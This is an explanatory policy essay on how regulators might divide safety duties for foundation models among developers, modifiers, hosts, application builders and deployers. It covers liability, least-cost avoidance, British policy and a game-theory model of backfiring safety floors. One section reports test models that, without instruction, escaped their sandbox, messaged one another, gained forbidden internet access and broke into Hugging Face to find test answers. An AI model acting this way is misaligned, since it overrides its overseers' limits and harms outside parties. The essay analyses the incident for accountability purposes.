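# Allocating regulatory duties for foundation models across the AI development stack

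## The layers of the AI stack and the duties a regulator can impose

A foundation model is an AI model that its developer trains on broad data and that others can adapt to many tasks. The best-known kind are the large language models behind ChatGPT and Claude. The AI stack is the chain of parties involved in building, supplying and using such a model: the companies that make chips and rent out computing power, the developer, the websites that distribute models, the firms that modify them, the firms that build products on them, and the organisations and people who use those products. A government that wants foundation models to be safe has to decide which duties to give each party. The European Union's AI Act, which uses the term "general-purpose AI model", gives different duties to the suppliers of models, the suppliers of products and the organisations that use those products.

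Earlier AI systems mostly did one job. A bank, for example, would train a system to predict loan defaults from past loans with known outcomes, and a new job usually meant building a new system. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, attribute the shift away from such systems to how developers train general-purpose models. The developer of a language model hides words in a very large body of text and trains the model to fill them in, so the text itself supplies the right answers. A model that does this well has formed an internal representation of language that is also useful for tasks it wasn't trained on. Adapting the model is then separate work from building it. One common method is fine-tuning, or further training on a much smaller dataset. Much of the legal difficulty arises because someone can fine-tune a model without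 knowing how the developer built it, and without the developer knowing what the fine-tuning is for.

Adaptation is also cheap, which is a large part of why one model ends up in thousands of products. Fine-tuning usually costs less than 1% as much as the original training, according to research cited in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025). The paper also notes that Microsoft's service for building on OpenAI's models grew from about 1,000 organisations in early 2023 to 18,000 by the end of that year. Those customers use a closed model, so they send requests to someone else's servers and never hold a copy. Anthropic sells Claude in the same way to companies that build applications on it, and 11,900 of its customers spend more than $100,000, according to *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026).

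Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters (the weights), run them and change them. Alibaba, a Chinese company, says its open Qwen models have more than 300,000 derivatives (Rai, 2026, *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*). Hugging Face, the largest site for publishing and downloading models, counted 151,448 on its own pages, with roughly 180 to 210 new ones appearing each day, according to a report that Constellation Research quotes. Even the lower figure is far more than Alibaba could inspect.

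Developers also build derivatives of derivatives. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) reconstructs family trees among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. One IBM language model had 18 direct descendants: five fine-tuned versions and 13 compressed copies that need less computing power. Only two of the 18 had descendants, but the family still included 146 derivatives over five generations. Someone who downloads a fifth-generation model may have no dealings with IBM.

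### From the chip maker to the user

A party is upstream if it is nearer to the training of the model, and downstream if it is nearer to the final use. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) more precisely defines one organisation as upstream of another if it provides inputs that materially enable the other's AI work. The paper extracts relationships among about 9,700 organisations from more than 13,000 public documents, and describes the result as a network rather than a line, since many firms are upstream in one relationship and downstream in another. The order of layers in *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* (Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang, 2024) is still good enough for assigning duties, where what matters about each layer is what the people in it can see and change.

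Chip makers such as Nvidia and cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services are involved before a model exists. A cloud provider knows who its customers are and how much computing they buy, and it can cut a customer off, but it does not ordinarily know whether a model gives good medical advice. Data suppliers know what is in their datasets and can remove material, though some, such as the web archive Common Crawl, did not assemble their data specifically for AI.

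The developer sees the training data, the training process and the test results, and can change anything about the model before release, but it cannot foresee most of the model's uses. Its power after release depends on whether the weights are public. The developer of a closed model can monitor traffic, block abusive customers and fix a fault for everyone at once. The developer of an open-weight model cannot do these things for copies that others run. Even with a closed model, as Srikumar and colleagues acknowledge, customers can still get around the safeguards with clever prompts and sometimes by fine-tuning.

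Model hosts make models available to others. Hugging Face (2026) reported more than 2 million public models on its site. A host can take down a model or refuse to list it. A host that also runs models on its own servers can monitor how people use them, so it is in much the same position as a firm that has its own application.

The modifier knows its own data and purpose, and it can change how the model behaves, for better or worse. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) describes fine-tuning as joint production, in which the provider supplies the base model and computing power while the downstream firm supplies specialist data and expertise. But the modifier has only partial knowledge of the model. Williams and colleagues cite an experiment in which fine-tuning on harmless, widely used datasets unintentionally weakened a model's safety training. A modifier that knows little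 about the original safeguards may not notice that they have gone.

An application builder decides which model to use, what instructions and tools to give it, how to check its output and what the customer sees. Distribution platforms, such as app stores and social networks, see the finished product or its output and can remove either. The deployer is the organisation that uses the product in its own work. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which took its definitions from American and Australian government standards, uses the word more broadly, to include firms that put AI into products for customers. A deployer usually cannot alter the model, but it decides which staff use the product, for which cases, and who checks the result. The individual user knows best what a particular answer is for but, as *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out, may not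 know about failures that people further up the chain have already found.

Companies further down the stack therefore know less about the model but more about how it is used. Better communication would only partly solve this problem. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), which deals with AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools, argues that some risks arise only once a builder has combined a model with particular tools in a particular setting. No developer could have found these risks before then, because they did not yet exist.

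One company may also occupy several layers. OpenAI, for example, trains models, runs a chatbot and operates a store for other people's applications. Duties therefore have to attach to roles rather than to types of company, and a firm with three roles would have three sets of duties. According to Srikumar and colleagues, this kind of integration leaves fewer gaps in responsibility, but outsiders can see less and one firm controls more.

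### A wrong dose and a biological weapon

Suppose a start-up takes a foundation model, fine-tunes it on clinical records and sells a product that writes up hospital notes from recorded consultations. A cloud firm hosts the product and a hospital buys it. A note lists a dose ten times too high, a busy doctor signs it, and a nurse administers the drug.

The developer could have made the model more accurate overall, but it could not test a product that did not yet exist. The cloud firm could see that its servers were working. The start-up could have measured dose errors on real consultations before selling anything, and built the product to check every dose against the recording and a table of safe ranges. The hospital could have required a pharmacist to confirm unusual doses. Most of the practical ways to prevent such errors were therefore downstream, with the start-up (which is both modifier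 and application builder) and the hospital.

Suppose someone uses the same foundation model for help in making a biological weapon. The hospital is irrelevant, and the notes product mostly is too. The developer can leave dangerous material out of the training data, train the model to refuse, test what dangerous information it still provides, and withhold the release if it provides too much. If the model is closed, the developer can also detect the requests and ban the account. If it is open-weight, the person can download it and run it on private hardware, where nobody downstream can intervene. The start-up matters if its fine-tuning has weakened the model's refusals, because someone could then use its hospital-notes product to get around the developer's safeguards.

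Barriers outside the AI stack can also help prevent a biological attack. Wang and colleagues trace a "risk chain" from a malicious intention to a biological idea, to data such as a pathogen's genome, to a live organism that someone must culture, test and disperse. The later steps need materials, equipment and laboratory skill, and governments can act on them directly by screening orders of biological material or licensing the researchers who handle dangerous agents. Wang and colleagues think these physical barriers probably hold even if AI makes the knowledge easier to get, but they also describe how AI could weaken them, for instance by finding a route that uses uncontrolled materials. Within the AI stack, the developer still has the strongest means of prevention.

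Other harms can be addressed at more layers of the stack. Srikumar and colleagues discuss non-consensual intimate imagery, where developers can screen training data, modifiers can add content filters, hosts can remove models tailored to produce it, application builders can detect and report abuse, and social networks can limit its spread.

### What a duty can require

Regulators turn to testing more readily than to any other duty. A law can require a developer to check whether its model gives real help with weapons, or a start-up to measure how often its medical notes contain a wrong dose. California's S.B. 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to assess, before release, whether a model could cause or materially enable critical harm. Wang and colleagues object that tests of a model on its own miss the users, the product and the workplace, which together determine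 what goes wrong. This objection is strong for wrong doses but weaker for weapons, because what an expert could extract from the model depends much less on which product it is in.

A duty of mitigation requires a party to act on what it finds by filtering data, training the model to refuse some requests, blocking certain outputs or adding a second check. Security duties require a party to protect the model and the systems around it from theft and tampering. They matter a great deal when the weights are closed, but hardly at all once the developer has published them.

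Documentation passes what the developer knows about the model's weaknesses down the stack to the start-up, but much of that information is lost in practice. Laufer and colleagues found that only 67% of the models on Hugging Face had a model card, the standard description of a model's uses and limits, and that the cards tended to get shorter and more formulaic from one generation of a model family to the next. Incident reporting passes information up the stack. The hospital is the first to learn of the wrong dose but cannot retrain the model, so other hospitals benefit only if its report reaches the start-up, the developer or a regulator.

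A regulator can also limit release. It might require a developer to give access in stages, keep the model on its own servers, or not release it at all. These are the strongest duties, and for open weights a regulator must impose them before release, since nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have copied. Restrictions on use are milder, because a law or licence forbids certain purposes without restricting the model itself. Srikumar and colleagues doubt that licences achieve much, because they are hard to enforce. Laufer and colleagues' study of model family trees supports this doubt. They found that licences drift from restrictive towards permissive over successive generations, sometimes contrary to the terms of the original model.

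### Rules in advance and liability afterwards

All of these duties apply before anyone gets hurt, so a regulator can penalise a developer for skipping a test even if the model turns out to be harmless. Under liability, a patient sues after being injured, a court decides who must pay, and the prospect of paying gives every firm in the chain a reason to take care. Liability is attractive because no official has to work out in advance what a good dose check looks like.

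Under product liability, as Wang and colleagues explain, an injured person can hold every party in the chain of sale liable, and the court lets those parties settle among themselves who finally pays. The maker of a component is liable only if the component was defective, if the integration made it defective, or if the maker took a substantial part in the integration. This "component parts doctrine" depends on a court being able to tell the component from the product. A faulty brake is still a brake once fitted to a car, but fine-tuning changes the model itself, so it may be very hard to establish afterwards whether the wrong dose came from the developer's training or the start-up's. Foreseeability is another obstacle to holding the developer liable. Courts do not generally hold telephone makers responsible for crimes that people plan over the phone, and a developer will argue that its model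 should be treated the same way.

Liability can still help in the case of the wrong dose, since there is an identifiable patient, a hospital record and a loss that money can partly make good. But the claim will often be hard to prove. Williams and colleagues found surprisingly few verifiable cases of harm from modified models, and they suggest that one reason may be the difficulty of tracing a harm to a modification. A lawsuit over the weapon would come too late. The damage could be irreversible and larger than any company could pay for. Wang and colleagues otherwise prefer to regulate uses, but they accept that rules aimed at the technology itself can be justified for risks of this kind. The drawback is that the regulator must decide what to require while the evidence is still thin.

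A legislator writing duties for this chain has to settle three questions. The first is who should carry each duty, given that one firm usually understands the model and another understands the patient. The second is how much a duty should grow as models become more dangerous, and how to measure that danger. The third, which may be the hardest, is what the law can fairly demand of a developer that tried to remove a danger during design and only partly succeeded.

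## Who is best placed to prevent a harm

A legislator deciding who should carry a duty can ask who controls the cause of the harm, who knows about the risk, who could prevent it at the lowest cost, and who benefits from the activity. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, proposes a similar list for foundation models: control, foreseeability, capability and benefit. One company often meets all of these criteria, which makes them easy to confuse. When different companies meet them, the legislator has to know which criterion matters most.

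### Four criteria

A party has control over a cause of harm if it could change something that would make the harm less likely. Control depends on timing. A developer can change the training data only before it trains the model, while a hospital can change who checks its notes at any time. A company still has control even if it fails to use it. Teichmann's principle is that responsibility should increase with control. For example, only the deployer can make sure that a staff member is ready to step in when a product goes wrong, so Teichmann makes the deployer responsible for that.

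Knowledge of a risk has to include what a party could find out with reasonable effort. Otherwise a company could avoid duties by not testing for risks. Different parties also know about different risks. In Teichmann's examples, a developer can foresee that criminals will use a language model to write malicious software, and a hospital can foresee that its doctors will rely too much on a diagnostic tool.

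The cost criterion comes from the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, whose book *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) argued that accident law should minimise the sum of the harm accidents do and the expense of avoiding them. The law should therefore put the cost of an accident on the party that can avoid it most cheaply, now usually called the least-cost avoider. Suppose wrong doses in AI-written hospital notes do £2 million of harm in an average year. The start-up could prevent them with an automatic check for £100,000, the hospitals with extra pharmacists for £1 million, and the developer by retraining the model for £5 million. The start-up is the least-cost avoider. Retraining would be wasteful even if nobody else could act, because it costs more than the harm.

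The burden of a precaution has to include any usefulness the model loses. A developer might need very little engineering to train its model never to mention drugs, but the model would then be less useful to every doctor and pharmacist who uses it. This burden also differs from what Teichmann calls capability, meaning a party's expertise, resources and technical access, because an expensive precaution is still expensive when a rich company can afford it.

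The benefit criterion assigns duties to whoever gains from the activity. Teichmann compares it to the polluter-pays principle. For example, a bank that saves money by using AI to score loan applicants should spend some of the savings on making sure the scores are sound. One reason is fairness, and another is that a company will take too many risks if it keeps the profits while others suffer the harm. But a party can benefit greatly from an activity without being able to make it safer.

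### Where the criteria agree and where they conflict

In the wrong-dose case, the start-up is the strongest candidate for the main duty on control, knowledge and cost, with the hospital a close second. It is less clear who benefits most. The start-up earns the sale, the hospital saves its doctors' time, and the developer collects a small fee on every note as well as fees from thousands of other products. If benefit were the only criterion, much of the duty might fall on the developer, which can do the least about this error.

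Who is best placed to prevent a harm depends on its cause. If a model tends to drop decimal points when it summarises long recordings, whatever product it is in, the developer controls the cause, and one repair may cost less than a hundred start-ups each working around the fault. But the developer, which can repair the fault, may not know about it until a hospital finds it.

In the biological weapon example, the developer of a closed model is best placed to prevent the harm by the criteria of control, knowledge and cost. Benefit is again an awkward criterion, because the attacker gains from the dangerous answer and no law can rely on the attacker to prevent the attack. The developer receives a subscription fee from the attacker, but it also profits from selling a model capable enough to be dangerous, which is a fair reason to make it pay for safeguards. The developer of an open-weight model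 may earn nothing from the copy the attacker uses, and has given up control of it.

The least-cost avoider may be outside the AI stack. A company that sells synthetic DNA, for example, might stop some attacks by screening orders more cheaply than any AI developer could. The UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, its 2024 response to a public consultation, named such screening as a policy priority. Screening would not excuse the developer from having its own safeguards. If screening stopped 90% of attempts and the developer's safeguards independently stopped 80%, 2% would get through both, compared with 10% through screening alone. When one successful attack could kill a great many people, the developer's safeguards are worth having even if screening is cheaper.

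Some of these conflicts are easier to settle than they look, because knowledge and money can move between companies. The law can make a developer tell its customers what it knows, and a contract can make one company pay for another's precautions. Control is much harder to move, since a hospital that rents a model can't retrain it, whatever the law or its contract says. It therefore makes sense to require action from the parties that have control, starting with those that can act most cheaply. Knowledge then helps decide who must inform whom, and benefit helps decide who should pay. Teichmann takes a similar approach to disputes between a developer and a modifier, asking who controls the relevant aspect of the model and who can fix it.

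### The case for upstream duties

The argument for putting duties on developers starts from their small number. In *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, Brown (2023) explains that only a limited number of companies can train large models, because training takes so much capital and rewards scale so heavily. A regulator can get to know a dozen companies well, but not the many thousands that build on their models. One objection is that the number of developers may grow, and that there are already hundreds of thousands of modified versions of open-weight models. The reply is that most of these versions get their abilities from a few base models, so duties on the developers of those models still cover much of the danger. This reply is weaker when a modifier adds a dangerous ability that the base model lacked.

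Developers also have far greater resources than most deployers. Teichmann argues that they have the researchers and computing power to look for hidden biases and unexpected abilities, while most deployers have to take the model as it is. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has more than 100 technical specialists, according to *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a statement to Parliament by the minister for AI (Narayan, 2026). A start-up with ten employees could not repeat that work. But a developer with more money may still not know how a hospital ward runs, and some developers are small. The argument from resources therefore supports requiring developers to test and repair the model itself, but gives little support to making them responsible for every product.

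It is also more efficient for the developer to fix a problem once than for each downstream business to fix it separately. The UK government gave the example of a biased model used in both healthcare and recruitment services, where a single flaw could cause discrimination in both. Teichmann's example is a language model that sometimes reveals personal data from its training set. The developer can reduce these leaks for everyone by adjusting the training or adding filters.

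An upstream fix that suits one product may damage another, so the comparison has to count any usefulness that products lose. Suppose the fix costs F, reaches n products and reduces their usefulness by an average of d each. If the firm behind each product could instead take an equally effective precaution at a cost of f, the upstream fix is cheaper when F + nd < nf, or equivalently F/n + d < f. For example, if F is £10 million and n is 10,000, the developer's work costs £1,000 per product. If each firm's own precaution would cost £20,000, the upstream fix is cheaper as long as the average product loses less than £19,000 of usefulness.

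With enough products, F/n becomes negligible, and the comparison is between d and f. Hardly any product needs to give instructions for growing a dangerous pathogen, so refusing to give them barely affects the average product, although it does hinder some biologists. Refusing to discuss drug doses would ruin the hospital-notes product and many others. The case for preventing harm upstream is therefore strong for the pathogen weapon and weak for most wrong doses, even though one fix would reach every product in both cases.

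Supporters of upstream duties add that downstream firms cannot inspect how the developer trained the model. Existing law often holds these firms responsible anyway, as the UK government illustrated with a fictional accountancy firm. The firm buys a recruitment tool that another company built on a foreign foundation model trained on biased employment records, and a rejected candidate claims discrimination. The accountancy firm would commonly be liable as the last company in the chain, although it had the least chance of finding the bias and could not remove it.

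A downstream firm can test a model without seeing how it was made, but this works much better for finding common errors than rare ones. If the start-up tries its product on 5,000 consultations and the model gets one dose in 100 wrong, it should see about 50 mistakes. If the rate is one in 100,000, the start-up has only about a 5% chance of seeing any, yet a product that writes ten million notes a year would make about 100 such mistakes. The developer is better placed to find and fix rare errors because it can run many more tests and change the model afterwards. But access to the training does not give it full understanding, and the UK government acknowledged that developers do not always know what a model can do before they test it.

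Firms could also deal with the problem by contract. Calabresi suggested that, when it is unclear who the least-cost avoider is, the law can put the cost on whoever can most easily pay others to act. A start-up that is liable for wrong doses could then demand better information or a better model from its supplier. But Brown points out that some companies that serve customers directly, perhaps including small British businesses, lack the power, access or capability to deal with every risk. Brown also describes how illegally mined Brazilian gold may have ended up in phones and games consoles despite suppliers' codes of conduct and audits. Brown's framework for allocating responsibility is based on transparency, incentivisation, efficacy and accountability. In practice, regulators would require information to flow down the chain and give downstream firms a way to report problems to the supplier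 best placed to fix them.

### The case for downstream duties

The main argument for downstream duties is that harm depends on the setting. A model that sometimes misstates a number is dangerous in a program that records drug doses but only a nuisance in one that suggests film titles. Even when making the case for duties on some developers, the UK government thought that, for the large majority of AI systems, regulating how people use AI in a particular context was more effective than regulating the technology. Biological weapons are the obvious exception, since instructions for making one would be as dangerous from a film program as from a medical one. Supporters of downstream duties can accept this exception and keep the general rule, as the government in effect did.

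BSA, the software industry's trade group, makes a related argument about knowledge in *Effective Accountability Along the AI Value Chain*, saying that "responsibilities should fit the role of the company". In BSA's account, developers know how they built a model but generally not how other companies use it. Integrators, which put models into applications and sometimes fine-tune them, know what they changed. Deployers know the facts of a particular use, and BSA considers them generally best placed to add human oversight, review outputs, hear complaints and judge whether the use matches the product's purpose.

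BSA is right that a developer cannot foresee every use, and a law that required it to would be unworkable. But a developer can foresee kinds of use. It can easily predict, for example, that someone will use a capable language model for medical notes. The developer of a closed model can often see such requests arriving, but it cannot tell from them whether a doctor reads the note before signing it. A sensible duty would therefore cover the kinds of use and misuse that a developer could reasonably anticipate, and leave the start-up and the hospital responsible for how the model is used on a particular ward.

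BSA also compares its proposal with privacy law, which gives different duties to the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data and to the contractor that processes the data on its instructions. The comparison supports dividing duties by role, but it fits foundation models badly, because the contractor acts for its client, whereas a developer makes most of the important decisions about a model before the start-up becomes a customer. BSA's examples are also ordinary business software, such as tools for loan decisions, meeting notes and contracts. None involves a person who wants to use the model to hurt people, which is the case where the argument for duties on the deployer is weakest.

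Upstream duties may also delay downstream products. If a required test holds up a model for three months, every product that needs the model is held up too, including the harmless ones. An upstream fix is efficient because it reaches many products at once, but that reach also spreads the harm from a bad rule. In 2024 the UK government worried that binding measures brought in too soon could quickly become out of date, fail to deal with the risks, or stifle innovation.

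However, leaving the duties downstream also has drawbacks. The government used the example of the accountancy firm partly to show that companies may be reluctant to adopt AI if they are held responsible for faults they cannot find. A three-month delay to one model might do less damage than thousands of small firms each hiring lawyers and testers, or deciding not to use AI. Which does more damage will depend on the duty, and on how companies change their prices and their own efforts to prevent harm in response. The objection is a good reason to keep upstream duties narrow, but it does not show that there should be none.

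### A break-in by models under test

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, the model-hosting site, disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the intruders were its own models. OpenAI had been testing how well they could attack computer systems, with its usual safeguards reduced to measure their full ability. Without instruction from any human, the models got out of their isolated environment, reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face to look for answers to the test.

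OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the intrusion to a research model that the company used only internally and never meant to release. No other company had modified that model, built applications on it or deployed it, and it had no outside users. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already publicly available, also took part and copied some private test data into a public dataset, but its customers had no part in the test. BSA and Teichmann divide duties among a chain of companies, but no such chain existed here, so only OpenAI could have had a duty to run the test safely.

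The criterion of control is easy to apply here, because OpenAI chose the tests, reduced the safeguards and ran the computers. It could have stopped the tests or isolated the models better, so it had control in the relevant sense, even though it lost control of what the agents were doing. A duty based on control therefore has to include maintaining that control, by containing a model, monitoring it and being ready to shut it down. Afterwards, OpenAI locked away the research model, delayed some training runs and began building more isolated test environments.

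By OpenAI's own account, an internal team noticed in late May that agents were leaving messages for one another and gaining forbidden internet access. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), and the staff on call decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. On 5 July the company opened a security incident after the agents' activity had knocked out an internal service, but the people leading the response did not understand the significance of the agents' messages. They fixed some faults and the tests resumed. OpenAI connected its models to the Hugging Face break-in only on 20 July. OpenAI could say that it had not known if knowledge meant only what the people in charge had understood, but it had several weeks' warning if knowledge includes what the company could have learned by combining its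 own reports.

Under Calabresi's approach, the victim can be the least-cost avoider, and Hugging Face could have had stronger defences. Its security team did detect and stop the activity on its own systems. But the agents also entered accounts on other services, and nobody could have predicted which ones they would try. Better containment at OpenAI would have protected all the possible targets at once, which is the same advantage that an upstream fix has over thousands of separate precautions. OpenAI also stood to benefit most directly from the tests. All four criteria therefore identify OpenAI as best placed to prevent the harm, but a law whose duties began only when a developer released or sold a model would not have covered the research model. It therefore matters whether a law, including the EU's, covers unreleased models.

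### Britain's debate over binding duties

British ministers have accepted much of the argument for upstream duties since 2024 without putting it into law. The Conservative government of the time said that developers of highly capable general-purpose systems faced "the least clear legal responsibilities" even though their systems presented some of the greatest potential risks. It expected every country to need legislation eventually. But it would legislate only if existing safeguards and legal powers were inadequate, if ministers doubted that all the relevant companies would carry out their voluntary commitments properly, and if targeted measures could reduce the risk significantly without unduly harming innovation or competition. A government could agree that developers are best placed to prevent a harm and still wait years for evidence that all these conditions were met.

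The Labour government was still undecided about further AI regulation in the autumn of 2026. Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026) quoted a spokesperson saying that ministers should not assume the existing framework would always be enough. A few weeks later, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that the government was struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address. On 12 October Narayan told Parliament that the country could not rely solely on AI companies to assess their own risks, but announced no binding duties for developers. Ministers had instead worked with the companies and the US government to keep AISI's pre-release access to models.

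The government did propose one new power. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes a 19 October amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, meant to help the government learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats. Detailed rules and consultation are to follow. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads the clause much more broadly, as giving ministers wide discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. Even on this reading, a power to inspect would not place a general duty on developers to prevent harm.

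A committee of MPs asked for such a duty in November. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) found that Britain had no legislative framework for the safety of the most advanced AI. It identified ten gaps, including no statutory power to access models, no power to stop a deployment, and weak controls on what developers do with models internally before release. The committee considers AISI's work invaluable, but points out that AISI is not a regulator and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee it access to new models. The committee also counters the argument about innovation, saying that safety rules could speed up adoption because people will not adopt AI widely unless they trust it.

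The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a new AI law on 6 December. Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*, reports Reynolds's view that independent testing before release should not become a legal duty, and that Britain could lose access to the most advanced models if it passed such legislation. Officials reportedly also feared that creating a new regulator could make AISI lose its early access to American systems. This is the worry about upstream burdens on a national scale, except that a developer might withhold a model from Britain instead of delaying it for everyone.

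Reynolds's objection applies regardless of who is best placed to prevent a harm. American and Chinese companies make most of the leading models, so the companies with the most control over them are largely outside British jurisdiction. Labour MP Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee, replies that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. That would give it some influence over foreign developers that want British customers. But terms of sale alone would not have covered the research model that broke into Hugging Face, because OpenAI never offered it to anyone.

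## What happens when only one layer is regulated

The cost comparison in the wrong-dose example took everyone else's precautions as fixed. The start-up could prevent the errors with a £100,000 check, provided the developer keeps its model as accurate as before. If the law holds only the start-up to a standard, the developer may spend less on accuracy and leave the start-up to prevent the additional errors.

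Benjamin Laufer, who also co-wrote the study of model family trees, gives an everyday example in Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* Suppose a food safety law makes restaurants inspect every ingredient but puts no duties on their suppliers. The suppliers may relax their own checks because they know the restaurants will inspect everything anyway. A legislator therefore needs to know how one party will react to a duty on another. But Laufer goes too far when he concludes that debates about which single actor is best placed to prevent a harm miss the point, since it still matters what each party's precautions cost.

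### The rules of the game

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, study these reactions with a game between two firms. One is the developer. The other is a specialist that adapts the model for a particular field, like the start-up with its hospital notes. In the simplest version safety is a single number that starts at zero, and the game has four steps:

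1. The regulator announces a safety floor for the developer's model (θG), for the specialist's finished product (θD), or for both.
2. The firms agree how to split the revenue. The developer gets a share δ and the specialist gets the rest.
3. The developer brings the model to a safety level β₀, or walks away.
4. The specialist raises the safety level to β₁ and sells the product, or walks away. If either firm walks away, both get nothing.

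The specialist's floor applies to the finished product, so whatever the developer has contributed counts towards it. The payoffs are:

- Developer: δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²
- Specialist: (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

Here r is the revenue from each unit of safety, and c₀ and c₁ set how expensive safety is for each firm. The costs are quadratic because each further improvement is harder than the last. Both firms earn money from the safety of the finished product, but each pays only for its own contribution.

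Solving the game starts with the last move, which is the specialist's. Without regulation, the specialist adds safety until one more unit would cost as much as its share of the extra revenue, which happens at (1 − δ)r/2c₁. It adds this amount whatever the developer has done. The developer can foresee this, and by the same reasoning it contributes δr/2c₀.

When the specialist, which moves last, is subject to a floor, it brings the product to the higher of that floor and the level it would have chosen anyway, or withdraws if doing so would lose it money. The developer then has only two levels worth comparing. One is its usual δr/2c₀. The other is the lowest level that satisfies its own floor and keeps the specialist from withdrawing, which is the larger of θG and θD − √((1 − δ)rθD/c₁), or zero if neither is positive.

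### A worked example

Suppose r, c₀ and c₁ all equal 1 and the firms split the revenue equally. Without regulation, each firm contributes 0.25, so the product reaches 0.50. Each firm receives 0.25 in revenue and pays 0.0625 in costs, leaving a profit of 0.1875.

Now suppose the regulator requires the finished product to reach 0.38 and requires nothing of the developer. This floor is below the 0.50 that the firms were already achieving, but it still lowers what they achieve. If the developer contributes nothing, the specialist has to supply the whole 0.38. That costs it 0.1444 out of revenue of 0.19, so it still makes a small profit and stays in business. The developer also receives 0.19 and has no costs. This is slightly more than the 0.1875 it earned before, so it drops its contribution from 0.25 to zero. The product falls to 0.38 because the specialist adds only 0.13 to replace the 0.25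 that the developer withdrew.

The same formulas give the results of other floors:

| Floors | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Product | Developer's payoff | Specialist's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Specialist 0.38 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.046 |
| Specialist 1.0 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1.0 | 0.41 | 0 |
| Developer 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.3125 |
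| Developer 0.5, specialist 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

### Why weak floors backfire

Laufer and colleagues say that a floor backfires if it leaves the product less safe than it would be without regulation. In the worked example, any floor on the specialist between 0.375 and 0.5 does this. They prove that every game of this form has some backfiring floor, provided that both firms get part of the revenue. For example, if the floor is 0.49, just below the unregulated level, the developer loses only 0.005 in revenue by letting the product slip to the floor, but saves the whole 0.0625 that it used to spend on safety. Whatever the costs and revenue, a floor close enough to the unregulated level creates the same incentive.

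A floor at or above the unregulated level can't make the product less safe, because any product that goes on sale has to meet it. But the developer may still leave most of the work to the specialist. With a floor of 1.0 on the specialist alone, the developer contributes just enough to keep the specialist from dropping out, and the specialist only breaks even. This strict downstream rule makes the product twice as safe as before, but at the specialist's expense. With a floor above 2.0, there would be no product, because the firms couldn't cover their costs however they divided the work.

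The danger also depends on the developer's share of the revenue. If that share is 10% instead of half, only floors between 0.475 and 0.5 make the product less safe, and they reduce its safety by at most 5%. The developer contributes only 0.05 without a floor, so it has little to withdraw. A 10% share may be closer to the hospital-notes case, where the developer collects a small fee on each note.

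The firms already know about the floor when they negotiate the revenue split, but they still don't solve the problem. In one of the proofs, the floor is 0.49 and the firms choose the split that maximises their combined payoff. The developer gets about 88% of the revenue, the specialist breaks even, and the product still settles at 0.49. A real start-up would be unlikely to sign such a contract without a payment up front, but the paper reports simulations in which the same floor also backfires under three other standard rules for dividing the gains.

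### Why firms might want two floors

With floors of 0.5 on the developer and 1.0 on the specialist, the product reaches 1.0 and both firms earn more than they did without regulation. Without the floors, each firm stops too early because it pays the full cost of its own contribution but gets only half of the revenue.

A promise by each firm to contribute 0.5 wouldn't solve this. Once the developer has contributed its 0.5, the specialist earns 0.25 if it keeps its word and 0.3125 if it contributes only its usual 0.25. If the specialist breaks its word, the developer earns 0.125, which is less than it would have earned without the agreement. The developer expects this, so it doesn't contribute 0.5 either. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by defecting although both would do better if neither did. The floors work as a commitment device because the law makes each firm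 contribute what it agreed to.

Laufer and colleagues prove that such floors exist in every one-attribute game where both firms share the revenue. If each firm contributes a small amount ε more than it would have chosen, the developer gains δrε − c₀ε² and the specialist gains (1 − δ)rε − c₁ε². Both gains are positive when ε is small enough. In the worked example ε is 0.25, which maximizes both gains. Stricter floors would reduce them. Floors of 0.75 for the developer and 1.5 for the specialist would make the product three times as safe as without regulation and return each firm's profit to its unregulated level of 0.1875. Even stricter floors would cut into those original profits, though a regulator may still think the extra safety worthwhile.

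The paper suggests that this could help explain why some firms openly call for regulation. The same model also offers a less flattering explanation. The developer earns even more when the regulator sets a floor of 1.0 for the specialist alone, more than double its payoff without regulation, so a developer that lobbies for rules on applications may be shifting the burden of regulation to specialists.

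### Adding performance

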